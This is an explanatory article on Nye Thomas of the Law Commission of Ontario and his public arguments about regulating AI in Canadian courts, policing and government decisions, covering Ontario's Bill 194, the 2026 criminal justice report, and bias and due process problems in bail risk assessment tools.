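# Nye Thomas on AI in the justice system: talks, interviews and commentary

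## Who Nye Thomas is and where these views were expressed

Nye Thomas is the Executive Director of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent body that studies the Canadian province's laws and recommends changes to them. Since 2019, Thomas has spoken and written about artificial intelligence in courts, tribunals, policing and government decisions about individuals. Thomas repeatedly argues that Canadian law lags behind the technology, that governments must build due process into AI systems, and that AI can either increase or reduce people's access to justice.

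Thomas came to the subject from legal aid and public policy. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025), Thomas joined the commission in October 2015. Before that, Thomas was Director General of Policy at Legal Aid Ontario, which pays for legal help for people who cannot afford it, and led an expansion of its financial eligibility rules. Thomas had also been Policy Director on provincial public inquiries, including the Ipperwash Inquiry into the death of Dudley George, an Indigenous protester whom a police officer shot at an Ontario park in 1995.

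Thomas joined the Strategic Advisory Council of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner in October 2025, according to an announcement by the Law Commission of Ontario. Thomas also sits on committees on innovation and access to justice at the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers and paralegals.

### What the Law Commission of Ontario can and cannot do

A 1964 statute created Ontario's earlier law reform commission, which the province abolished in 1996. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) began in 2007 and takes its authority from an agreement rather than a statute. The signatories were the Ministry of the Attorney General, the province's law deans, Osgoode Hall Law School, the Law Foundation of Ontario and the Law Society. In an early account of its role, the LCO conceded that law commissions lack the political and legal authority of legislatures and courts,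 and can earn at most a "moral" authority based on the quality of their work.

The LCO's criminal justice project followed its usual process. LCO staff and outside experts wrote a series of issue papers, the LCO consulted police, defence lawyers, court officials and civil liberties groups, and in October 2026 it published a final report with 29 recommendations. Ministers now decide whether to draft a bill, the legislature decides whether to pass one, and committees of judges and lawyers decide whether to change the rules of court. The LCO can only persuade, so it needs talks and interviews, which make up most of Thomas's record on AI.

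The LCO sets its own agenda and does not have to take up a question just because the government asks. The Law Commission of Ontario's *How We Make Change Happen* lists its present funders as the Law Foundation, the Law Society and Osgoode Hall Law School. The ministry, a founding funder, is not on that list, but it still appoints a member of the LCO's Board of Governors, and in May 2025 it appointed an assistant deputy attorney general. The LCO has also said that it counts government uptake as one measure of success and considers the government's interest when it picks projects. Its recommendations are its own, but its staff have reason to propose things that a government might accept.

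Two LCO lawyers lead the AI work day to day. Ryan Fritsch runs the criminal justice project, and Susie Lindsay runs the civil and administrative justice project, which covers matters such as welfare, child protection and immigration.

### The legal ideas behind the arguments

Automated decision-making (ADM) means software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to an official. It need not involve machine learning. The example Thomas uses most is the risk assessment tool that many American courts consult at bail hearings, when a judge decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. According to Thomas's slides for the Law Commission of Ontario's *Access to Justice Week Data and Design Symposium* (2019), the tool applies a weighted list of risk factors against historical data to produce a score for how likely the accused is to miss a court date or commit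 a crime before trial. The judge then uses the score in deciding on release, conditions or detention. The tool's calculation only produces the score, so people still have to decide what a high score should lead to.

Canada has examples outside the criminal courts too. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Civil and Administrative Justice System*, Lindsay described a model that the federal immigration department had trained on the factors that matter in visitor visa applications. The model recommends some applications for approval and sends others for further review.

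Due process is a person's right to know the case against them, answer it before an impartial decision-maker and have the result reviewed. Procedural fairness is the term for much the same thing in Canadian administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. In *Algorithms and Justice*, Thomas (2019) divided due process into fairness, notice, rules of evidence, a hearing, reasons and appeals. How much of each a person can claim depends on the setting, so someone who may go to jail can demand more than someone applying for a visitor visa. Software complicates all of these parts. An applicant who does not know that a program flagged the file has had no real notice, and an official who cannot explain the program's output will struggle to give reasons.

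Access to justice is people's practical ability to understand, use and afford the legal system, especially people with low incomes. The shortfall in Canada is large. At a March 2023 webinar covered in Law360's *ChatGPT cannot be a panacea to access to justice*, Fritsch estimated that millions of people cannot get answers to everyday legal questions. Lindsay observed that governments in the United States and Europe had brought AI into benefits, housing, child welfare, immigration and criminal justice, the fields that most concern access-to-justice advocates. People who depend on legal aid are therefore among the most likely to have a government algorithm applied to them, which may be part of why Thomas, a former legal aid policy director, took up the subject.

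Canada divides responsibility for justice between the federal and provincial governments. The federal Parliament makes criminal law, including the rules on bail, sentencing and evidence in criminal trials. The provinces run the courts, most policing, most prosecutions, legal aid, welfare and child protection. A bail algorithm in an Ontario courtroom would operate under the federal Criminal Code, but provincial institutions would buy it, supply its data and use it, so no single legislature can write all the rules for it. The Law Commission of Ontario acknowledged this in its 2026 recommendations on AI evidence, which refer to the "shared jurisdiction" of the two governments. Thomas works for an Ontario body and presses mainly for Ontario legislation, but he also comments on federal rules.

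### The public record, 2019 to 2026

These are the main occasions on which Thomas, or the LCO under Thomas's direction, addressed AI in public.

- 10 May 2019: Thomas published the commentary on algorithms in *Slaw*, a Canadian online legal magazine, to announce an introductory session on AI for lawyers.
- 18 June 2019: Thomas and Fritsch addressed the International Legal Aid Group, a network of legal aid officials and researchers, in Ottawa, as the Law Commission of Ontario reported; their paper, Fritsch and Thomas's *AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2019), came out that month.
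- 8 October 2019: Osgoode Hall Law School released a podcast episode, OzCasts' *4 Questions For* (2019), with Thomas and Carole Piovesan of the firm INQ Data Law.
- 30 October 2019: Thomas spoke on bail algorithms and due process at a Law Society symposium, the subject of Law Times' *‘Ethical’ artificial intelligence no silver bullet to due process issues, says panel*.
- Late 2020: Thomas gave the interview in Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making*, about an LCO study of American courts that came out that October.
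- 2021: Thomas gave an interview on the LCO's second AI report for Canadian Lawyer's *‘The train is coming’*.
- 28 April 2021: *The Lawyer's Daily* published an interview on the same report, now in the archive as Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021).
- June 2023: the LCO gave a presentation on AI and legal aid to the International Legal Aid Group at Harvard Law School; the Law Commission of Ontario lists it without naming the speaker.
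- October 2023: Thomas previewed the Law Society's Access to Justice Week in Law360's *AI, digitization of courts to be discussed at Ontario A2J Week*.
- 23 October 2023: the Law Commission of Ontario (2023) held a webinar for that week on AI and access to justice, with Thomas as one of three presenters.
- 26 March 2024: Thomas published a short paper on the choices facing regulators, Thomas's *Regulating AI* (2024).
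- 15 July 2024: Thomas and Fritsch criticised Bill 194, Ontario's bill on AI in the public sector, in interviews for Burns's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* (2024).
- 28 October 2024: Thomas, Fritsch and Lindsay were the speakers for a session on Ontario's AI rules, the Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Webinar for Access to Justice Week 2024* (2024).
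- 15 November 2024: Thomas and Lindsay had a date before the legislature's justice committee on Bill 194, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Appears Before Bill 194 Standing Committee*.
- 2024: the LCO gave a presentation on AI at Osgoode's International Access to Justice Forum, again with no speaker named in the Law Commission of Ontario's list.
- 2025: Thomas and Fritsch wrote the opening paper of the criminal justice series, Thomas and Fritsch's *Paper 1 Intro and Summary* (2025).
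- 29 May 2025: Thomas spoke in Vancouver to the heads of Canada's law reform agencies about AI and access to justice, as the Law Commission of Ontario posted that day.
- 27 October 2025: Thomas and Fritsch were the speakers for an online session on AI in criminal justice, the Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO at A2J Week 2025* (2025).
- October 2026: the Law Commission of Ontario published its final report on AI in criminal justice, from the project that Fritsch leads and for which Thomas co-wrote the opening paper.

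Thomas does not appear to have written a newspaper op-ed on AI; the *Slaw* commentary comes closest. In August and September 2025, Thomas was due to speak to American bar presidents and at a conference in Toronto. The Law Commission of Ontario announced that both talks would be about access to justice and did not mention AI.

### How to read the record

Thomas usually speaks for the LCO, and these sources don't set out a personal philosophy of AI that differs from the LCO's. The 2024 paper carries Thomas's name alone and opens in the first person, but it soon presents its positions as what "the LCO believes". Thomas does much the same in conversation, saying "I believe" in the 2020 interview only to vouch for the safeguards in the LCO's own report.

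Not every Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) document should be attributed to Thomas. Under the LCO's *Good Governance Policy* (2025), the Board of Governors makes the final decisions about projects and final reports, so the 29 recommendations of 2026 are the institution's even where Thomas helped prepare them. Other people also do much of the writing. *Accountable AI* (Lindsay, 2022), the LCO's main study of AI in government decisions, has Lindsay as its principal author and lists Thomas among the contributors as Executive Director. It also states that the LCO's findings do not necessarily represent the views of its funders or advisers, so Thomas's statements should not be read as the Law Society's position either.

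Thomas is most easily confused with Fritsch, because the two often appear together and Fritsch now gives many of the interviews. Burns quoted both in the July 2024 article, but its most memorable line, which contrasts AI in a spell checker with AI that decides on bail, is Fritsch's. When the LCO opened its consultation on criminal justice the next spring, Burns interviewed only Fritsch for *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI* (2025). Thomas only moderated the March 2023 webinar on ChatGPT, and the LCO's views in the press coverage were again Fritsch's. Thomas was also the moderator for a December 2021 discussion of regulation, which Law Times announced in *Panel to discuss role of litigation and regulation in managing justice system*. Moderating these two events is little evidence of Thomas's own views.

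The 2019 slides and the 2024 paper are Thomas's own text, but most of the rest is either a sentence or two that a reporter chose from a longer conversation, or an advance notice with a title and a list of speakers. Short quotations can mislead. In its account of the October 2019 symposium, Law Times quoted Thomas as saying that "if the data is inherently discriminatory it means the outcome is inevitably discriminatory". Thomas was summarizing what some critics argue, and went on to say that the reality was less simple, but out of context the quotation sounds like a call to ban the tools. In the slides from the same day, Thomas presented both the critics' case and that of people who give the tools qualified support, and left open whether anyone can overcome the discrimination problem.

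## The argument that Canadian law lags the technology

Thomas made this argument most plainly in 2021, when the LCO published its second paper on AI. Thomas wrote the paper with Lindsay and Erin Chochla, an LCO student scholar, and summed it up for Canadian Lawyer as "The train is coming." The argument has five steps.

1. Public bodies are adopting AI. Thomas told the magazine that public sector interest in these systems was "exploding".
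2. The systems affect people's rights. Thomas's examples were decisions about bail, welfare and healthcare.
3. Existing rules do not cover much of this use. Only the federal government had tried to regulate it, and the co-authors called the lack of anything similar in the provinces an "extraordinary regulatory gap".
4. Other countries have already made the mistakes. American reformers first backed risk assessment tools as a cure for racist decisions in criminal courts. Within a few years many had turned against the tools over racial bias, secrecy and poor data.
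5. Canada should therefore legislate before the harm occurs. Thomas wanted provinces to pass statutes modelled on the federal rules, list the AI systems they use in a public register and assess each system's impact.

In 2021 the first step of the argument rested mostly on foreign evidence. Thomas and the co-authors cited a study by Stanford and New York University researchers, which found that 45% of the 142 American federal departments and agencies it examined had experimented with machine learning. They had no such figure for Canada, where no central list existed and systems often came to light only through freedom-of-information requests, press reports or procurement websites.

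The Canadian evidence is better now. According to *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026), an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, *CBA National*, prosecutors may use pre-approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos and do research. Courts have used AI to help write judgments and to produce transcripts. Fritsch told Burns in April 2025 that police had used facial recognition and were using licence plate readers, though he also thought Canada had been fairly cautious. So the technology did arrive, but a program that helps a prosecutor write a memo is very different from the bail algorithms that worried Thomas in 2021. Facial recognition is more like those algorithms, since a false match can lead to a false arrest.

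### What kind of law: the March 2024 paper

Thomas's 2024 paper turns from whether to regulate AI to how, starting with the choice between soft law (voluntary guidelines and principles) and hard law (binding statutes and regulations). Thomas wrote that many developers and businesses prefer guidelines because they fear that rigid rules will stifle innovation and think guidelines better suit a fast-changing technology. Critics reply that guidelines are vague and nobody has to obey them. Some call them "ethics washing", a way to look responsible without changing anything. Thomas didn't choose between the two views in that passage, but the 2021 paper had already sided with the critics.

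Ontario has in effect tested voluntary disclosure. The province promised "no AI in secret" and set up an online catalogue where ministries could list their algorithms. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) reported in its *Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) that the catalogue held eight tools in March 2021, including a COVID-19 self-assessment, and the same eight in June 2024. Nobody outside government knows how many tools the ministries left off, but three years without an addition is hard to reconcile with the promise. It is the best evidence in the LCO's work that disclosure has to be compulsory.

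The next choice is between one broad statute and several narrow ones. Thomas's example of a broad statute was the European Union's AI Act, which runs to more than 100 pages and covers public and private systems. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), then before Canada's Parliament, ran to about ten pages and left most details to later regulations. Britain had no AI statute and asked existing regulators to apply five principles. Narrow rules include New York City's law on AI in hiring and the bans or limits on police facial recognition in more than 20 American jurisdictions. A broad law leaves fewer gaps, but Thomas thought it would miss problems specific to policing or government decisions. In Canada, a federal law would also not cover matters under provincial jurisdiction, so Thomas wanted provincial statutes regardless of what happened to AIDA.

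Thomas described laws that put heavier duties on more dangerous systems, and the paper's summaries of these laws contain two small errors that don't affect the argument. The paper lists three risk levels in the EU Act: prohibited, high and low. The Act also has a level between high and low for systems such as chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Law Commission of Ontario correctly counted four levels in its submission that June. The paper also lists two levels in AIDA, high and low, but the bill named only "high-impact" systems and left their definition to regulations, as the federal ministry explained in a summary quoted by Best Lawyers.

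Thomas wrote that an AI and Data Commissioner would be largely responsible for enforcing AIDA, but the bill as introduced gave the enforcement powers to the minister, who could delegate them to a commissioner from the minister's own department. AIDA was therefore further from the independent oversight Thomas wanted than the paper suggests. Thomas did point out that the bill gave people harmed by an AI system no new right to sue. The paper has the least detail on disclosure. It notes only that jurisdictions differ on what to disclose, when and to whom.

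Thomas preferred a "smart mix" of hard and soft law. Federal and provincial statutes would set minimum duties for every system and heavier ones for risky systems, require registers and create an independent oversight office. Guidelines, directives and "playbooks" would add to those duties. This is sensible but loose, because almost any combination of rules could count as a mix. The LCO's submission three months later was clearer about what belonged in the statute. The LCO wanted the statute to require a register and impact assessments and to name human rights and procedural fairness among its aims, but would let regulations set the criteria for exceptions and prohibitions.

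### How the law changed, 2021 to 2026

The federal rules that Thomas praised in 2021 are the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute. It took effect in April 2019, and departments had to follow it from April 2020. The Directive sorts systems into four levels by likely impact and sets duties for each, but it binds only federal institutions and does not extend to criminal justice. It can cover a federal program that sorts visa applications, but not an Ontario welfare program or a police force's facial recognition. Thomas told Canadian Lawyer that the Directive was a good start with a limited scope.

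AIDA, which the federal government introduced in June 2022 mainly to regulate business, would not have filled the gap. The Law Commission of Ontario complained in *Paper 5 Systemic Oversight* (2025) that AIDA provided no oversight of AI in government and law enforcement. The bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. That left private companies without a federal AI statute, but it changed little for the courts, police forces and welfare offices that Thomas cares about most.

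Ontario introduced Bill 194 in May 2024. The LCO responded with 11 recommendations. Its basic complaint was that the AI provisions, at a page and a half, were too short to protect anyone. The bill's stated aims mentioned privacy but not human rights. It required no register or impact assessment, created no oversight officer and left nearly every rule to regulations, which cabinet can make without a vote in the legislature. The LCO also asked for a public review within two years and a pause on high-risk systems until the rules were ready. In July, Thomas told Law360 that privacy was important but public bodies also needed to design their systems with human rights in mind. A ministry spokesperson promised to review all feedback thoroughly.

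The bill became law on 25 November 2024 without the LCO's amendments. The preamble to the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) still refers only to "protecting privacy", and the Act has no register, oversight officer or two-year review. *Privacy Commissioner* (Singh, 2024) reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, also criticised the Act, saying that the lack of transparency and explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians.

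The AI rules are in that law's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA). The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16, which include all the AI sections, into force on 29 January 2025. The AI sections apply only to public bodies named in regulations, and mostly only in circumstances the regulations specify. In March 2026 the government filed two regulations, one on cyber security and one on children's data, both effective that July. The law firm Hicks Morley noted in its *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) that neither dealt with AI, so the AI duties were in force but did not yet apply to anyone. In April 2026 Christopher Parsons of the privacy commissioner's office called the Act "no more than an empty shell", according to Urosevic's *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (2026).

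Soft law has partly filled the gap. In January 2026 the province's privacy and human rights commissions issued joint principles for AI in public bodies. Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes them as setting clear expectations for how institutions design, use and retire these systems. But these expectations are not legal duties, and Thomas's objection to guidelines also applies to them.

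EDSTA takes most of its list of public bodies from Ontario's two freedom-of-information Acts. In June 2024 the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) told the government that those Acts did not include police, courts or tribunals. This looks wrong about police, because the Act for municipal bodies lists police boards among its institutions, and Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial* describes information appeals against several Ontario police services over facial recognition. By 2025 the LCO said only that the law left it unclear how far regulations could reach police, courts and tribunals. If the freedom-of-information Acts cover police boards, cabinet could bring them under EDSTA by regulation, without going back to the legislature. Courts are not institutions under either Act, so including them would require an amendment or a new statute.

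A new federal statute for police and courts does not appear to be coming soon. In its 2026 national AI strategy, the federal government promises to modernize privacy law and introduce online safety laws, but HRD's *Ontario’s AI hiring law has been in force for 5 months* (2026) notes that neither has a firm timeline. Neither would set rules for a municipal police force or an Ontario courtroom. Ontario has shown that it can legislate on narrow uses of AI. Since 1 January 2026, it has required employers with 25 or more employees to disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen or assess applicants. It has not passed an equivalent disclosure law for people whom the police identify with AI.

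### The October 2026 report

The Law Commission of Ontario published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) on 22 October. In the executive summary, quoted by So (2026) in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, Fritsch and Thomas wrote that "no Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations" on AI use by police or criminal courts. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* likewise lists no express statutory rules on AI in criminal proceedings, and the research review *AI & Policing* found no AI-specific legislation for police.

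The finding is true of laws written for AI in policing and criminal courts, but it would be too strong if applied to Canadian governments in general. Since September 2023, for example, Quebec has required public bodies to tell people when software alone made a decision about them. In Ontario, the Toronto police board has its own AI policy, but this is a form of self-regulation and does not bind other boards.

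The LCO's remedy combines several of its 29 recommendations:

- **A framework.** Ontario would adopt a single "responsible AI" policy for police, prosecutors, courts, defence lawyers and legal aid.
- **A statute.** The province would amend EDSTA or pass a companion law with compulsory risk categories. Systems would have to comply with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, human rights and privacy law, and judicial independence. A precautionary principle would also apply, which roughly means that doubt about a system's safety is a reason to hold back.
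- **A supervisory body.** A dedicated agency would oversee AI in criminal justice. Until it exists, the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency would take on extra duties.
- **A register.** The public would be able to see which AI systems the justice system uses.

Most of this is Thomas's 2021 list applied to criminal justice, which shows how little of that list Ontario had adopted. The proposal for a dedicated supervisor goes further than the interview did, though the 2021 paper had already called for independent oversight.

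The Law Commission of Ontario heard from more than 1,400 people across Ontario, according to CBA National, and reported broad consensus on the need for clear legal standards and meaningful oversight. Its advisory committee included people from the Toronto police, the provincial prosecution office and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, who often disagree about police powers, so agreement among them carries some weight. Still, people who take part in a consultation on AI probably worry about it more than most, and it is easier to agree on "clear standards" than on what a particular statute should forbid.

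### Would a statute slow innovation and date quickly?

People who think Canadian law lags the technology can point to AIDA. The government introduced it five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by late 2023 the minister was proposing amendments to cover general-purpose systems. A drafter could fairly conclude that it is safer to pass a short Act and put the details in regulations, as Ontario did.

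Thomas and the LCO have two replies. The first is that regulation helps innovation, because people accept systems they trust. Thomas and his co-authors asserted this several times in 2021 without measuring it. Later events in the United States give it some support. CBA National reported that in 2026 more than 50 American cities cancelled their licences with Flock Safety, which makes licence plate readers, and that privacy concerns had led to a public backlash. Cities that buy a system quickly and then drop it gain little from the speed. This is evidence that distrust can lead cities to drop a system, but not quite evidence that a statute would have prevented the distrust.

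The other reply is that good legislation can be both proportionate and adjustable. The Law Commission of Ontario wanted the heaviest duties to fall only on the systems that cause the most concern, and its two-year review would have identified outdated rules. This reply is fairly convincing, because a duty to disclose a system or assess its risks does not depend on the kind of model used and so should become outdated more slowly than a technical standard. Ontario's record also shows the danger of the alternative. When Parsons called the province's flexible Act a shell, it had been in force for more than a year and the government had still not used it to write any AI rules.

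The LCO's appeal to a "growing national and international consensus" has held up less well. In June 2024 it cited AIDA and President Biden's executive order on AI as models. AIDA never became law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, then called that December for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The trend has not simply reversed, because American states kept legislating, 38 of them in 2025 by CBA National's count. But Ontario now has to justify a broad AI statute by the harms it would address, rather than by saying that everyone else is passing one.

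### Does existing law already cover it?

A federal department spokesperson told Global News that AI is "subject to existing laws and regulations", such as those on privacy and competition. Existing law constrains public bodies further, because they must also obey the Charter, human rights codes and administrative law. A commentary in Burnaby Now's *AI and criminal justice* urged Canada to enforce those laws vigorously against public authorities that use AI. It also criticised Bill 194 for exempting police and leaving out human rights, which shows that a person can want both better enforcement and new legislation.

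The LCO accepts that existing laws apply but argues that they work too late and one case at a time. A lawsuit requires someone who knows that an AI system played a part in a decision and can afford to challenge it. Fritsch told Law360 that even then, criminal cases can narrow to a set of technical facts, so leaving judges to make the rules through individual rulings would "cause a lot of problems". In 2021, Thomas and his co-authors said that statutes would give judges clear standards to apply when cases arose.

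The Ontario appeals over facial recognition fit this account. Existing law let people request police records, but they had to pursue one police service at a time and could not make a force assess the technology before using it. The LCO's reply therefore succeeds on prevention, but it is weaker against the claim that old law can still be effective after the fact. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that Canadian courts have ruled on the lawfulness of facial recognition under ordinary privacy law, and one appeal court ruling on the Charter can change what every police force in a province may do. Thomas's phrase "under- or unregulated" is therefore safer than "unregulated" alone.

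New legislation can also leave people relying on older law. Ontario's EDSTA creates no duty of care that a person could sue on, and its section 13 provides that failing to comply does not affect the validity of a decision. If a ministry kept secret an AI system that regulations required it to disclose, and the system helped to refuse someone a benefit, that person could not have the refusal overturned on the ground that the ministry broke EDSTA. They would have to argue that the process was unfair under administrative law or breached the Charter or the Human Rights Code.

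## The argument that due process must be built into AI systems

To argue that an automated decision was unfair, a person has to find out what the software did. If the government bought a system that nobody outside the vendor can inspect, a right to complain afterwards may be of little use. Thomas therefore wants governments to decide how people can challenge a system at the time they design or buy it. Thomas used American bail tools to make this argument at the October 2019 symposium and again in the late 2020 interview.

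Thomas told the symposium that bail was the most common use of AI in American justice in 2019, and that the tools operated in jurisdictions with more than a quarter of the country's population. Reformers had welcomed them as a way to replace money bail, which keeps people who cannot pay in jail, with decisions based on evidence. Thomas told Law Times in 2020 that the tools were meant to expose the subjective decisions of police, prosecutors and judges, who had penalized African Americans much more heavily than whites. He said they were not meant as a law-and-order or cost-cutting measure. As more courts adopted the tools, problems emerged that the reformers had not expected. Thomas divided them into problems with data and problems with due process.

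The Pretrial Justice Institute was among the reformers who turned against risk assessment tools, declaring that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution", according to *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, Silver and Christian's 2020 commentary on the LCO's report of that year. In November 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessments.

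The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) called its 2020 report *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*, but the tools are still in use, and "fall" now looks premature. RAND's May 2026 survey of AI in criminal justice lists risk assessment among the activities that AI supports. According to *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), an LCO paper that Thomas co-edited, American courts increasingly rely on AI risk scores as expert evidence, while the European Union restricts them. Thomas's figure of a quarter of the population dates from 2019 and may be out of date.

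### The data problem

"Not all data is discriminatory, but all data is biased," Thomas said at the symposium, according to Law Times. Crime data contains only what the police noticed and wrote down, so it is always biased in the sense of being incomplete. It becomes discriminatory when the gaps put one group at a disadvantage.

Suppose, for example, that two groups reoffend equally often, but police watch group A more closely and catch a larger share of its reoffenders. A tool then learns from the arrests. For simplicity, assume the only information it has about people is their group, which in practice it might infer from a postal code.

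| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police catch | One half | One quarter |
| Arrests in the data | 100 | 50 |
| Risk that the tool learns | 10% | 5% |
| True risk | 20% | 20% |

The tool rates group A as twice as risky as group B, although their true risk is the same. If a court treats anyone above 8% as high risk, it will flag everyone in group A, including the 800 who will not reoffend, and nobody in group B, including the 200 who will. More data of the same kind would not help, because the tool would only estimate the wrong rates more precisely. Comparing the predictions with later arrests would not reveal the error either, because the police recorded the same rates that the tool predicted, 10% for group A and 5% for group B.

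Now suppose that police catch half of the reoffenders in both groups. The tool then estimates a 10% risk for each group. The data are still biased, since they miss half of the reoffending, but they no longer favour one group. Records of missed court dates may be closer to this case, because the court notes an absence regardless of where police patrol. Uneven policing is therefore less of a reason to distrust a prediction that someone will miss court than a prediction that they will commit a crime. Court records can still count against people who cannot get time off work.

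Leaving race out of the formula does not solve the problem. Silver and Christian point out that the tools still use arrests and criminal records, which can correlate heavily with race. They also cite the LCO's example of Broward County, Florida, where a risk assessment tool was likely to falsely flag Black defendants as future criminals.

People can also disagree about what makes a tool fair. In a summary quoted in Slaw's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform* (2021), the LCO said that the choice of statistical measure can decide whether a tool looks discriminatory or race-neutral, and called this the "metrics of fairness" issue. In the example above, a developer could call the tool fair because, correctly, its predictions match the arrest rate in each group. A critic could reply, also correctly, that it flagged 900 people in group A whom police did not arrest again, and none in group B.

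Human judges are biased too, and nobody can inspect a judge's mind. D'Andrea and Christian concede much of this. They write that when people assess risk, instinct and bias can pass for professional opinion, and people in similar circumstances get different treatment. A tool is easier to check in one way, because researchers can run it on thousands of old files and change one fact at a time. Demanding a tool free of bias would be unreasonable when the judge who would otherwise decide is also biased, so the useful comparison is between judges who see the tool's score and judges who do not.

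This objection is weaker on due process. A judge has to give reasons, the defence can answer them and a higher court can overturn the decision, but a bare score comes with none of these safeguards. One judge's prejudice also affects only the people who appear in that courtroom, while a faulty tool can repeat the same error across a province.

### Why a score is hard to challenge

The due process problem would remain even with better data. An accurate tool will still give the wrong score if a clerk has entered someone else's conviction in the file, and the accused needs a way to find and correct the mistake. Thomas told Law Times that American jurisdictions had introduced the tools without procedures that let people understand the recommendations, challenge them or appeal, and that the predictions were "very, very difficult to challenge".

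Bail hearings make this worse because they happen so quickly. In Canada, D'Andrea and Christian write, defence lawyers argue bail on serious charges after hearing only a synopsis of the case, before the prosecution has disclosed its evidence. If the prosecution also produced a risk score, the lawyer could go ahead without an explanation of the score or ask how the tool worked while the client waited in jail. The accused would have a right to challenge the score, but using that right would mean days in custody. This is perhaps the best argument for building in due process from the start, because information about a bail tool is most useful if the defence has it before the arrest.

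A score is also easy to misread. It describes how people with similar characteristics behaved, and a judge cannot tell from it which of them the accused will resemble. Silver and Christian cite the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, who noted that lawyers and probation officers tend to treat a high score as a fact about the individual. Deciding which scores count as "high" is also, according to the LCO summary quoted in Slaw, "an explicit policy choice, not a statistical or technical outcome". American developers often build such choices into a "release matrix", a chart that turns scores into recommended conditions or detention.

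Thomas warned the symposium that data can be "transfixing", and said that predictions should not become policies without regard to each accused person's full context. Section 493.2 of Canada's Criminal Code already requires judges deciding bail to give particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous people and of other vulnerable groups overrepresented in the justice system. D'Andrea and Christian ask whether admitting a score that cannot take account of these circumstances would circumvent the section. A judge could give the score less weight, but it is hard to know how much less without an explanation of the score.

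### The safeguards Thomas proposed

Law360 Canada reported that in the April 2021 interview Thomas asked for public registers, impact assessments, disclosure of data and a built-in procedure for challenges. Governments also use AI to check benefit programs for fraud. A woman's welfare payments could, for example, stop after a program flags her file.

The woman, or more likely a legal clinic, could find out from a register that the ministry uses fraud detection software. The register would not show that the software had flagged her, so she would also need individual notice.

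In an impact assessment, officials would answer a set list of questions about a system's effects and publish the answers. This helps the woman most if it happens before the ministry uses the program, because officials may discover that it flags people whose earnings vary from month to month. If the ministry goes ahead anyway, she can cite the published answers to show that it knew of the risk. An assessment could also catch the error in the bail example, but only if someone asked whether the tool predicted crimes or arrests.

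Thomas wanted "strong disclosure" of data because people had traced some systems' faults to their training or calibration data. The woman's lawyer might learn that the program was trained on past fraud investigations, and that investigators had concentrated on a few neighbourhoods. Welfare and police files contain private information about other people, so a workable rule would probably give the public a description of the data and let independent experts examine the files.

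All of this would leave the woman better informed but still without her payments. To get them back, she needs to be able to challenge the decision, which requires reasons she can understand, a chance to correct the record and an official or tribunal with the power to restore the money. Thomas said regulation must have these protections "built in", and admitted that the details can get "pretty technical". The protections would also differ between settings. Thomas called fairness "context specific" at the 2019 symposium, and a procedure that suits a benefits appeal lasting weeks would be far too slow for a bail hearing.

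Of the four safeguards, the register helps the general public most. Without mandatory disclosure of AI systems, Thomas said, "we actually don't know how they're being developed", who is developing them or for what purpose. This also applied to the police, since some Canadian agencies were starting to use predictive policing, which tries to identify likely offenders or places where crimes may happen. Silver and Christian give the example of Clearview AI. Several Canadian forces, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), used the company's facial recognition software, and the public did not know until the press reported it. Until then, anyone the software wrongly identified would have had little reason to ask about it.

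Critics can object that disclosure does not make a complex model understandable. The "black box problem", as Thomas described it, is that the systems are hard to understand and people cannot get disclosure of how they work. Disclosure solves the problem where secrecy is the only difficulty. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a common American bail tool, uses nine factors with published weights, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a client's score by hand.

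A large neural network is different, because a lawyer would learn almost nothing from its billions of numerical settings if they were published. The lawyer would be better served by knowing what the system predicts, what data it learned from and how often it is wrong about people like the client. An expert could also change the inputs and watch the output, but even that might not explain why this client received this score. The objection is therefore right about disclosure on its own, but it is a poor reason to ask for less. If the law requires reasons for a decision, a public body should not base the decision on a model that none of its officials can explain. Neubauer and Thompson (2025) write in *AI at Trial and on Appeal* that Canadian trial courts already apply a related rule to new technology: whoever relies on it must prove it reliable, and the other side must be able to challenge it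 fairly.

### Two court cases

In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the court considered these questions only after Wisconsin had bought COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and imposed six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had weighed the answers behind his scores, but its developer treated this as a trade secret.

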